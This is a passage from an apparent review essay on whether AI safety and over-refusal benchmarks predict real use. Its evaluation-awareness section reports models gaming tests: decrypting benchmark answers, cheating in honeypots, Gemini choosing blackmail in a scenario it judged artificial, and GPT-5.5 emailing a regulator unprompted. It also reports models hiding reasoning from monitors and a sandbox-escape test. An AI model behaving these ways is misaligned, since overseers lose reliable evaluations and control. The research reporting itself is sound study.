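By the last row, the analyst is asking how to do what the attacker did, because repeating the attack is a quick way to learn what the attacker got. An intruder could have typed the same words. Answering the first message and refusing the last may be reasonable given the information the model has, but it leaves the analyst without an answer they legitimately need.

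A short message can still make its purpose clear. "server breached, need to reset creds, what could they have dumped from memory" is 13 words long and includes both the attacker and the defensive aim. An experiment should therefore vary length and stated purpose separately, using long and short versions with and without the purpose, and run each version many times. That would show how much each cue affects a given model's answers. Finding out which version people actually type would require logs or an experiment with real deadlines.

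### When the answer is poor, or there isn't one

Time pressure also affects what people do with a bad answer. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), online participants chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying rules shown on the screen. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, and otherwise a second-best or wrong one. Participants under time pressure saw a 60-second countdown on each puzzle.

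In an experiment with 316 people, some saw an AI's recommendation together with the puzzle. Under time pressure, this group took 41 seconds per puzzle instead of 76 and followed bad recommendations 59% of the time instead of 41%. Their average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.74. The average score of people without any AI fell much more, from 0.66 to 0.51.

Having the AI therefore gave an advantage of 0.11 without time pressure and 0.23 with it. A refusal leaves a user in roughly the same position as the people without AI, but with less time left. These gaps are imprecise because the groups without AI were small, and logic puzzles about aliens are very different from work in a hospital. Still, the result suggests that a refusal disadvantages users most when time is short.

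In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed blocks. They did not rely on bad advice significantly more when timed. People who had worked under a time limit kept working quickly once it was gone. If prompting follows the same pattern, staff who learn to write terse prompts in emergencies might also do so on quiet days.

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, found something similar with an actual chatbot. They asked 393 people to read seven documents and write an essay on whether a town should accept a company's offer to deal with water the company had polluted. Among people given ten minutes, those who had the chatbot for the first third of the time averaged 3.80, and those who never had it averaged 2.75. Among people given thirty minutes, those who started without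 the chatbot tended to do better.

A conventional search engine gave the opposite result. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues, 2020), 109 clinicians and final-year medical students answered 16 clinical questions, first from memory and then with a search system for medical literature. Searching improved the rate of correct answers by 32% under low time pressure but by only 6% under high pressure. The two tools probably differ because search results take time to read, while a chatbot's answer is ready to use, whether or not it is correct. A clinician who gets a refusal from a chatbot may therefore have to fall back on a search engine, which helps less when time is short.

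Experts can also be misled by AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people trained in pathology to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. About 7% of the time, they abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's incorrect one. Time pressure didn't make this happen more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether time pressure increases reliance on automation, so the rise among the alien doctors may not be typical.

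People often know that they should check an AI's output. In *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), a small interview study of programming contests, every participant wanted to check or adjust it, but a lack of time and expertise made this difficult. One team compared answers from two models. A user whose request is refused could do the same, reword the request or explain its purpose, but each takes time. Even short waits seem to add up. In the news search experiment, Crescenzi and colleagues also slowed some searches by five seconds per step. People found enough articles in every task with neither a delay nor a time limit, but in only 76% of tasks with both.

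A benchmark counts every refusal equally, regardless of its effect on the user. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people using chatbots for mental health support, criticizes this because the effect of a refusal depended largely on what the system had led the user to expect. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) suggests that users may take an occasional refusal as a sign of caution but repeated refusals as a sign of incompetence. A defender who gets three refusals during one break-in might well stop asking.

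### Work as imagined and work as done

Test authors understandably tend to leave these conditions out. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with tools and procedures, distinguish "work as imagined" from "work as done". *Operational failures and how they influence the work of GPs* explains that work as imagined is an idealized view that ignores how people must adapt to changing conditions, while work as done is what actually happens.

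*Guideline developers are not the only experts* gives an example from the treatment of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Guideline writers may expect a full set of vital signs for every patient, but experienced family doctors sometimes skip some because they can tell a patient is safe to send home. If a rule required every measurement, some of these patients would have an abnormal reading, and the doctor would have to investigate an illness they didn't have.

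People who write test prompts naturally include the reason for asking, because they need other researchers to agree that the request is harmless. Telling practitioners to do the same in their own prompts sounds sensible, but they would probably skip it on a busy night, as they would a rule to take every vital sign.

Test authors may also hear little about what goes wrong. In the study of operational failures, family doctors rarely reported problems that began outside their practices, partly because they were busy fixing those problems for the patient in front of them. Someone who rewords a refused request, gets an answer and returns to the incident probably won't complain either, so complaints would undercount refusals among the people with the least time.

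## What audits of the benchmarks themselves have found

Researchers can learn a lot about a benchmark without seeing users' messages, by reading how it was built and analyzing how models score on it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examines how 210 safety benchmarks were built and finds that 81% test only known risks defined in advance. Another 33 search for new ways to trigger an already understood risk, and only two look for behavior that nobody had anticipated.

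Testing for known risks is sensible, but it would miss an unexpected problem like calculator hacking. The format of the tests is also narrow. About 68% of the benchmarks use a single message and reply, which excludes long conversations, such as one in which an administrator spends an hour pasting in evidence of a break-in. And 79% score safety only as pass or fail, so a mildly rude reply and a working recipe for poison could each count as one failure. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish degrees of harm. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and advise treating the exact counts as indicative.

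Their main objection is that the scores rely on "proxy chains", in which each step replaces one thing with another that is easier to measure. For example, a designer who wants fewer break-ins can't easily measure them, so the designer writes prompts that an attacker might send and reports the percentage that the model refuses. But attackers may write quite different prompts, and one who gets a refusal may find the answer elsewhere. If a model's refusal rate rises from 80% to 90%, it answers half as many forbidden requests on the test, but break-ins need not fall by half, or at all. A refusal that looks safe on a benchmark could even prolong a break-in at a hospital, if the person asking is the hospital's own analyst.

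The reviews give only a rough idea of how many tests use real users' prompts. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025), an older review, covered 144 open datasets published between 2018 and 2024. People, mostly the researchers who published the datasets, wrote 48.6% of them by hand. Another 18.1% came from templates with slots for different words. Language models entirely wrote 20.6% of the datasets released since 2023. The review reports "very few" naturalistic datasets but gives no count.

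Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, most of them not about safety. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 17.1% drew any of their items at random from a defined set of tasks, which is the closest any came to Brunswik's representative design. Even then, the set could be, for example, sentences from academic papers rather than requests from users.

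### Whether HarmBench measures one tendency

A benchmark score is easiest to interpret if a single tendency produces it. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is true of HarmBench scores, using results from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard hosted at Stanford University. Four of the leaderboard's five benchmarks contain requests that a model should refuse, so one trait, which the paper calls "harmful refusal", might explain the scores on all four. Three of them had too little variation to study because models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average, compared with 67% on HarmBench.

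Stewart and colleagues used pass/fail results for 81 models on each of 398 HarmBench items. Two LLM judges had rated each response, and the researchers counted it as a pass only if both gave it full marks.

A latent dimension is a scale that nobody observes directly but that researchers estimate from the pattern of passes and failures, much as examiners infer mathematical ability from a student's answers. In the simplest version, each model has one position θ on the scale, each item has a difficulty b, and

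P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model whose position equals an item's difficulty passes it half the time. With several dimensions, a model has a separate position on each. Differences in difficulty alone don't require a second dimension, since a hard item is one that most models fail. A second dimension becomes useful when each of two models tends to pass the items that the other fails.

HarmBench has three types of item: 199 direct requests for something harmful, 99 requests set in a longer context and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues compared a model with one dimension for each type to a model with a single dimension for all items. They also tried a model with one dimension for each of HarmBench's seven topics, and models with up to ten dimensions and no labels.

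More dimensions nearly always fit the existing data better, so the researchers hid 20% of the cells, fitted each model to the rest and predicted the hidden results. They did this with five different splits. Their main measure, log-loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual result, so lower is better. The last column converts log-loss back into a typical probability.

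| Dimensions | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One, simplest version | 0.330 | 72% |
| One, best version | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten, without labels | 0.282–0.287 | 75% |
| Three, one per type of item | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven, one per topic | 0.255 | 77% |

Stewart and colleagues also report a much worse one-dimensional result, 0.470, from a version that lets some items separate models more sharply than others. This result probably exaggerates the case against a single dimension. That version can in principle fit anything the simplest one can, yet it fitted even the visible data worse, which suggests that the software failed to find a good fit. The fairer comparison is with 0.322, which the three-dimensional model beat in every split.

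Copyright seems to explain much of the improvement. Models' positions on direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, but their positions on copyright requests correlated with these at only 0.451 and 0.603, respectively. Whether a model reproduces a song's lyrics depends largely on whether it memorized them in training, so its record on direct requests predicts this less well. When the researchers removed the copyright items, two dimensions still predicted better than one in every split, but only slightly (0.278 against 0.293). The one-dimensional statistical model in that comparison was also the kind that had fitted badly before. There is therefore strong evidence that HarmBench mixes copyright with something else, but weaker evidence for a further split between direct and contextual requests.

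The second test used the company that built each model, which was not recorded in the table. If only harmful refusal mattered, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same overall position should be equally likely to pass any given item. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models and found 13 items on which the likelihood differed, after correcting for the number of items tested. When they instead matched models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests, only one such item remained.

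A single score could create such differences by itself. If one company's models do better on copyright and the other's do better on direct requests, models with equal totals will differ on both types. But the drop from 13 items to one doesn't prove this is the cause. The researchers estimated the narrower positions from the same items they were testing, which could hide real differences between the companies. Models from the same company are also not independent of one another. When the researchers matched models by topic, two cybercrime items still differed.

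### How the mix of requests can reverse a ranking

These results affect what a score can predict. With several dimensions, a model can do better than another on one type of item and worse on a different type, so their ranking can depend on the mix of items users send. The mix would not affect the ranking if one dimension were enough and doing well on it always helped, because the model that ranked higher on that dimension would be more likely to pass each item.

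Suppose a benchmark for over-refusal contains two kinds of legitimate request. Some merely contain an alarming word, such as a question about killing a process. Others ask for help with security work that an attacker might also want, such as finding out which passwords someone could have copied from a server. Suppose also that the second kind makes up 10% of the benchmark but 80% of such requests from a hospital's security team.

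| Invented refusal rates | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with an alarming word | 2% | 12% |
| Security work | 30% | 10% |
| Benchmark (90% alarming words, 10% security work) | 4.8% | 11.8% |
| Hospital team (20% alarming words, 80% security work) | 24.4% | 10.4% |

Each overall rate is a weighted average. For example, Model A's benchmark rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. Model A looks more than twice as good on the benchmark, but it would refuse the security team more than twice as often. The models have the same overall rate when security work makes up a third of the requests. Each model behaves the same way in the test and in the hospital, so more realistic benchmark prompts would not fix the problem if the mix of requests stayed the same.

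Yu and colleagues recommend a similar calculation for harmful compliance: multiply the share of prompts in a category that a model fails to refuse by how common that category is in real use. They illustrate it with Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates on AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government and company rules, and with frequencies from WildChat. The model failed to refuse 2.2% of the prompts about self-harm and 15.2% of the sexual ones, a sevenfold difference. But sexual content was also about 120 times as common in WildChat (5.93% against 0.05%). Multiplying gives about 1 failure per 100,000 messages for self-harm and 900 for sexual content. (The paper prints about 120 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

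These figures are useful mainly for showing how much frequency matters. They are valid only if the model treats a WildChat user's message like an AIR 2024 prompt in the same category, which is in doubt. Many of the sexual messages also may not have broken any rules.

### Different benchmarks, different judges

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found that models rank differently on OR-Bench and XSTest, two benchmarks meant to measure over-refusal. It tested 21 openly available models, most of them small and some several years old. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, far more than any other model, but its rate on XSTest was only 1.6%, lower than most. Teuken, a European model, had the highest rate on XSTest, 11.1%, but only 4.6% on OR-Bench.

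This could be because XSTest's short questions and OR-Bench's rewritten requests resemble dangerous prompts in different ways, and a model may handle one kind of resemblance much better than the other.

The sizes of the XSTest rates are less trustworthy than their order. All are multiples of 1/450, and XSTest has 450 questions in total, counting both harmless and dangerous ones. If Al Hasan and Biswas divided by that total instead of by the 250 harmless questions, the true rates are 1.8 times as high.

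The choice of judge mattered much more for harmful compliance than for over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas had two LLM judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, label the responses. The over-refusal rates they produced correlated at 0.990, but the harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. On prompts about demographic groups, one judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. This roughly tenfold difference comes from scoring alone, before any attempt to predict rates in real use.

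The judges disagreed mostly about answers that combined some help with a warning or disclaimer. Many models also had rates of harmful compliance near zero, which leaves little variation to correlate. A human check did not settle which judge was better. One researcher read 50 supposed disagreements and agreed with one judge on 47 and the other on 41, which is impossible if the judges gave different labels in all 50 cases.

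The same study found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance, and concluded that the two are effectively independent. This seems to conflict with the finding by Cui and colleagues that models refusing more toxic prompts also refuse more harmless ones. Much of the difference comes from one model, Airavata, which refused the most harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones. Without it, the published OR-Bench rates correlate at about −0.4, so there is some trade-off. Cui and colleagues also measured refusals rather than harmful answers, and a model can answer a toxic prompt without saying anything harmful.

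*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Reasoning benchmarks mostly agreed with one another, as did knowledge benchmarks. Refusal benchmarks often did not, and some pairs had correlations near or below zero. A shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or free answers labelled by an LLM judge, predicted agreement better than a shared subject did.

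Desai and colleagues don't take the disagreement between refusal benchmarks as proof that the benchmarks are badly made, because there may be several kinds of refusal. But two benchmarks that rank the same models differently can't both correctly predict how those models would rank on refusing requests at a particular hospital.

### The defense of fixed synthetic sets

Fixed synthetic sets have advantages over logs. A developer can run the same prompts before and after an update, so any change beyond the ordinary variation between runs must come from the model or the scoring, not from a change in what users asked. Outsiders can also run the same prompts on every company's models. The audits of HarmBench and of the 56 benchmarks required this, because they used many models' responses to identical items.

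Synthetic prompts also have a privacy advantage, which makes them easier to release than real messages such as those of hospital staff. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) warns that collections of real conversations may contain identifying information even when users chose to share them, and it does not redistribute users' raw prompts. The safety benchmark in *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) was written entirely by language models, and there are plans to release it so that others can check and reproduce the results.

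The alternative to a public synthetic test is often a private one that nobody else can examine. In the SafetyPrompts review, 16 of 29 leading model releases reported safety results, and 11 of those 16 relied at least partly on undisclosed data. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. Those working in industry described internal evaluations that drew on user logs, user feedback and deliberate attempts to make models fail, rather than on published benchmarks. Such evaluations may well be better at predicting how models behave in real use, but outsiders can't verify this or compare companies.

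*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can keep giving the same score while leaving out much of what it is supposed to measure. Public prompts can also end up in training data, and one developer told Li and colleagues that a prompt is valid only until someone shares it. Only that developer regularly updated a published benchmark. The other four had not updated theirs and had no plans to, and one of them had lost the incentive because nobody reported whether anyone was using it.

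Designers could make fixed sets more useful for prediction, without publishing any logs, by reporting a separate refusal rate for each kind of prompt. A hospital could then count how often its staff send each kind and calculate its own weighted average. That average would still be wrong if the model treats carefully written requests differently from hurried ones of the same kind.

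## Whether models treat test prompts differently from real requests

A model can answer the same prompt differently in a test and in real use. One possible reason is that the model recognizes the test and changes its response accordingly. Another is that a chat product adds other material to the user's message, such as earlier conversations, which tests usually leave out.

### Three measures of recognition

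In their work on deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2 recognized tests. They collected trajectories (records of everything a model did in a conversation or task) from real ChatGPT conversations, replays of such conversations in which GPT-5.2 wrote a new last reply, and six groups of tests.

For the first measure, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read a whole trajectory and judged whether it came from real use or from an evaluation. The other two measures used the reasoning the tested model writes before it answers. One monitor checked whether the model had remarked, without prompting, that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Another looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might check.

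| Source of trajectories | Called a test when asked | Unprompted mention of an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (programming) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
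| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

Scheming means secretly working against the developer's aims, and reward hacking means getting a good score without properly doing the task.

The first column measures how well the model can identify tests when asked, while the others measure what it wrote unprompted. GPT-5.2 could identify almost every AIME problem as a test, but it rarely wrote about oversight while solving one. The zeros in the second column are unsurprising, because that monitor looked only for mentions of alignment tests. In the reward-hacking tests, the model often reasoned about oversight but seldom said it was being evaluated. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats unprompted mentions as a lower bound on awareness and the ability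 to identify tests when asked as closer to an upper bound.

Williams and colleagues read the detector's reasoning and found that it identified tests largely by obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations that it mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. A model that changed its behavior whenever it judged a conversation to be a test would also do so in about one in 19 real conversations.

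The close match between real and replayed conversations is reassuring, but the replays came from GPT-5.2's own traffic, so the earlier replies in each conversation were already in its style. A new model might have to continue from replies in a different style.

The suite contained alignment and capability tests but no ordinary refusal benchmark, such as XSTest or OR-Bench. A detection rate near 100% may not hold for such benchmarks. For example, a one-sentence question about killing a Python process doesn't look like an exam or ask for a file, though a benchmark's stranger questions might be easier to recognize as tests.

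### Recognition in newer models

As models have become more capable, they have become more aware of when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's own investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 more aware of their situation than its other recent models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that awareness in Chinese models had risen within a few months from near zero to not far below American levels.

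Measures of test recognition based on models' written reasoning may become less useful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarized some of the results in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. A model that can reason this much without writing could presumably recognize a test without mentioning it. In real ChatGPT traffic, mentions of evaluation fell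 from 10.3 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 2.2 with GPT-5.4, but this drop alone doesn't show that GPT-5.4 suspected tests less often.

Anthropic has tried to avoid this problem by looking at a model's internal activity. In the method Cheema describes, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript of a simulated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model seems to have treated the situation as a test and let this affect a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether the audits make the model look safer or less safe than it is.

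### When recognition changes behavior

At least one model has behaved differently after recognizing a test. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers, so its score in those cases didn't measure its ability to search.

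The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers suppressed some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training, including one for fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned evaluation less often and misbehaved more, which suggests that its suspicion of being tested had been improving its test results. However, a feature for suspicious content could also help a model notice suspicious real requests, so suppressing it might have made the model less careful in general.

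Models don't always behave better when they recognize a test. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* contrasts two findings. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that reasoning about evaluation led a model to take fewer covert actions. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini was more willing to act unethically when it recognized a scenario as artificial and took it for a puzzle or a hacking game. In one case, it reasoned that blackmail was the solution.

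*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), the best direct comparison of tests with production, also suggests that models don't simply behave well when watched. It studied agents on long tasks in which they might meet a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and have to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable situations in production. The gap was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong idea of what the test was for.

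Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective and naming an incorrect one moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. A model's guess about the purpose of a test therefore seems to matter more than its awareness of being tested, as Orne argued for human participants with the idea of demand characteristics.

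One later result looks like an exception. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes putting Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, a test environment that offers a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". With the same line, the cheating rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

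But besides announcing a test, that line describes it as measuring behavior, which comes close to naming the objective, so the result may be consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's. Peralice calls the work tentative, and chose this line because it had been the most telling change in an earlier experiment. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, even though it almost never cheated in most of peralice's honeypots. A developer who looked only at the honeypots could easily have concluded that the model was honest.

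These experiments measured cheating, covert actions and agents' decisions. None of them compared how often a model refuses the same plain request when it suspects a test and when it doesn't. Suspecting a test could make refusals more or less frequent. XSTest's harmless questions are written to resemble dangerous ones, so a model might mistake them for a test of whether it complies with harmful requests, and refuse more of them than it would if users asked. If it correctly recognized a test of over-refusal, it might refuse fewer.

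An experiment could add a line naming one objective or the other to each XSTest question and compare refusal rates with and without it. This would show how sensitive refusals are to the model's beliefs about the test, but not what the model believes when a nurse or a security analyst asks something similar.

### Attempts to make synthetic tests realistic

Artificial wording may give a test away, so researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program tried more natural wording in *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*. Petri is an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, tests another by playing the user over many turns and inventing the results of any tools the tested model uses.

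The researchers built generators that turned a short description into a prompt in the style of WildChat users, either by training models on real prompts or by showing a model many examples. They gave one generator to the auditor for five scenarios about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and ran ten audits of each. A judge model compared an audit with a real WildChat conversation and picked the one it judged to be real. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would pick the audit 50% of the time.

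The generator raised the win rate of the first message from 23% to 47%, almost as high as one could hope for, but did not improve the win rate of whole audits. The share of cases in which the judge cited unrealistic user behavior fell from 21% to 7%, but it still often cited the harmful subject matter and a story that unfolded too neatly. In one audit, it cited the oddly coherent and detailed writing of someone supposedly in crisis.

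The judge also mistook some real conversations for tests, and its reasons were mostly about harmful content, rarely about a neat story. People who write about a mental health crisis or a break-in may therefore look like testers because of their subject. If so, models would behave more similarly in tests and in real use for these people than for other users.

Ahlqvist and colleagues went further and had the auditor revise every action. At each step, the auditor drafted four possible actions, a copy of the tested model criticized each one for lack of realism, and the auditor revised them. After two rounds, the copy chose the most realistic version. The researchers then had the tested model compare whole audits with 20 real WildChat conversations.

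| Tested model | Win rate of ordinary audits | Win rate after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The revised audits were still far from 50%. The gains may also be somewhat overstated, since copies of the same model guided the revisions and judged the result. With a related version of the method, Claude Opus 4.7 almost stopped mentioning tests but could still pick them out, so a model's silence can be misleading. Its average score for voiced suspicion fell from 19% of the maximum to under 1%, but the audits still won only 11% of comparisons.

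A low win rate might reflect the audits' subject matter, because many involve dramatic situations that are rare in ordinary chats. To check this, Ahlqvist and colleagues began audits with the first user message from each of 50 real programming sessions and compared each audit with the session it came from. No single method raised the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. These audits opened with real user messages, so the invented events that followed must have made many of them recognizable as audits.

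Realism also changed the audits' results. In ordinary audits, the harm tended to be explicit, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In revised audits of the same scenarios, the harm was part of routine work or built up gradually, and the model more often went along with it, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5, by contrast, behaved better in the revised audits. Much of its earlier misbehavior was drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the revised audits no longer provoked them.

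Of the evidence in this section, this bears most closely on refusals, but it doesn't isolate the effect of recognizing a test. The revised requests were subtler as well as more lifelike, and a model might comply with a subtle request even if it knew it was being tested. The revised audits also followed their instructions less closely. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for following instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5, and by less for the other models.

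Ahlqvist and colleagues describe another approach, called LURE, which replays a record of an agent's real work and adds a test prompt as the last message. Evaluators could do the same with refusal prompts, for example by placing a question about stolen passwords at the end of a real session on securing a server.

### What a live product adds to the prompt

A model could answer differently in a product than in a test even if it never detected the test. Most benchmarks send each question to a model with no memory of earlier interactions, while a logged-in user of a product may get answers that draw on saved memories or past searches. Products also usually add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer.

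Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, compared chatbots' answers in real users' accounts with answers from stateless versions of the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, who pasted 13 synthetic prompts into their own accounts and copied back the answers. The researchers also sent the prompts repeatedly to the stateless models. Nine prompts asked for recommendations, such as films or restaurants. Two came from MMLU, a benchmark of knowledge, and two from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgment.

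Answers to all nine recommendation questions varied more in users' accounts than in stateless runs. When asked to recommend companies, the stateless model named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in users' accounts. In the accounts, the model gave all four possible answers to one medical question from MMLU, including some it never gave in the stateless runs. But Wang and colleagues had deliberately chosen benchmark questions whose answers already varied, so most questions would probably show smaller differences.

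They attribute the differences to personalization, which is plausible because an instruction shared by every user would not by itself explain why the answers varied so much between users. The design can't rule out other differences between the products and the stateless models, such as settings that control how random the answers are.

To test personalization more directly, Wang and colleagues simulated ten users by adding either a profile or earlier WildChat conversations to each of 514 MMLU questions. With added conversations, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer that had not appeared in ten stateless runs on 23% of the questions. Ten more stateless runs would probably also have produced some new answers, so this figure overstates the effect. Gemini's results are harder to explain by chance, because its scores in some simulated conditions were consistently lower than in every stateless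 run. The variation between simulated users was comparable to the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard.

None of the 13 prompts asked for anything harmful or likely to trigger a refusal. A history of months of security work might make a model more likely to help an analyst with stolen passwords. The attacks and malware in that history could also make it more likely to refuse. Researchers could test this by having analysts paste the same borderline requests into their work accounts and into new ones.

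Products may also have safeguards outside the model, which a test can omit. In one AISI experiment, researchers told Mythos 5.2 to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach. According to 凤凰网, the model refused in 64% of runs, but this was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. Customers using a version with safeguards could see more refusals, including some on legitimate requests.

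## Health advice tested with written cases, with people and in live conversations

Researchers have tested chatbots' health advice with written cases, with volunteers playing patients and in live conversations with a mental health product. No study tested one model in all three ways, and most measured how accurate or safe the advice was, not whether the model refused. But the studies cover similar enough topics to compare what each design can detect.

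### The same answer for different people

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators need to know who will follow a chatbot's advice. In its example, a chatbot asked how to get in shape for a big event might suggest eating a little less, but never under 1,200 calories a day. This advice is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

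A language model wrote the 48 test questions about health and personal finance, based on Reddit posts. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing these profiles. An LLM judge then scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and again with a client's profile provided. The table averages the scores for the three models.

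| What the judge knew | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Profile of a client with low vulnerability | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Profile of a client with medium vulnerability | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Profile of a client with high vulnerability | 2.9 | 3.0 |

For highly vulnerable clients, the same answers dropped by about two points, from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe".

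The direction of this result is plausible, but its size depends on how the researchers obtained the profiles. Before filling in a profile, the professionals had to describe the risks that unsafe advice would pose to that client, so they were likely to invent people whom generic advice could hurt. Kempermann and colleagues also acknowledge that no human expert checked the judge's scores. The judge may have marked answers down simply because the profile listed misfortunes. Researchers could test this by having professionals write good answers for the vulnerable clients and checking whether the judge scored those low as well.

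Real users often mention facts about themselves, which might lead the models to give safer answers. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues therefore added one, three or five facts from the client's profile to each question. In one version, they chose the facts using professionals' ranking of 14 kinds of fact by how much they matter for safe advice. In the other, they used regular chatbot users' ranking of the same 14 by how likely they would be to mention them.

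Adding facts helped highly vulnerable clients the most. When the judge knew the whole profile, realistic context raised their score from about 3 to almost 4. This closed roughly half of the gap, but the score was still about a point lower than when the judge didn't know the profile.

It made little difference whose ranking the researchers used, because the two groups mostly picked the same facts. On average, their top fives shared 4.5 facts for health questions and 3.75 for financial ones. This overlap seems to suggest that users know what to mention, although these users were looking at a list of 14 facts, which would have reminded them of things they might not think of while typing a question.

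Taking prompts from real logs wouldn't solve this problem. A log usually contains only what the user typed, so if the 17-year-old didn't mention anorexia, neither the model nor anyone scoring the conversation later would know about it. Scoring refusals has the same problem, because a log may not show whether a terse request about copying passwords came from an analyst or an intruder. Naturalistic prompts give a more realistic sample of requests, but researchers may still need facts from outside the log to score the answers.

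### Volunteers with a chatbot

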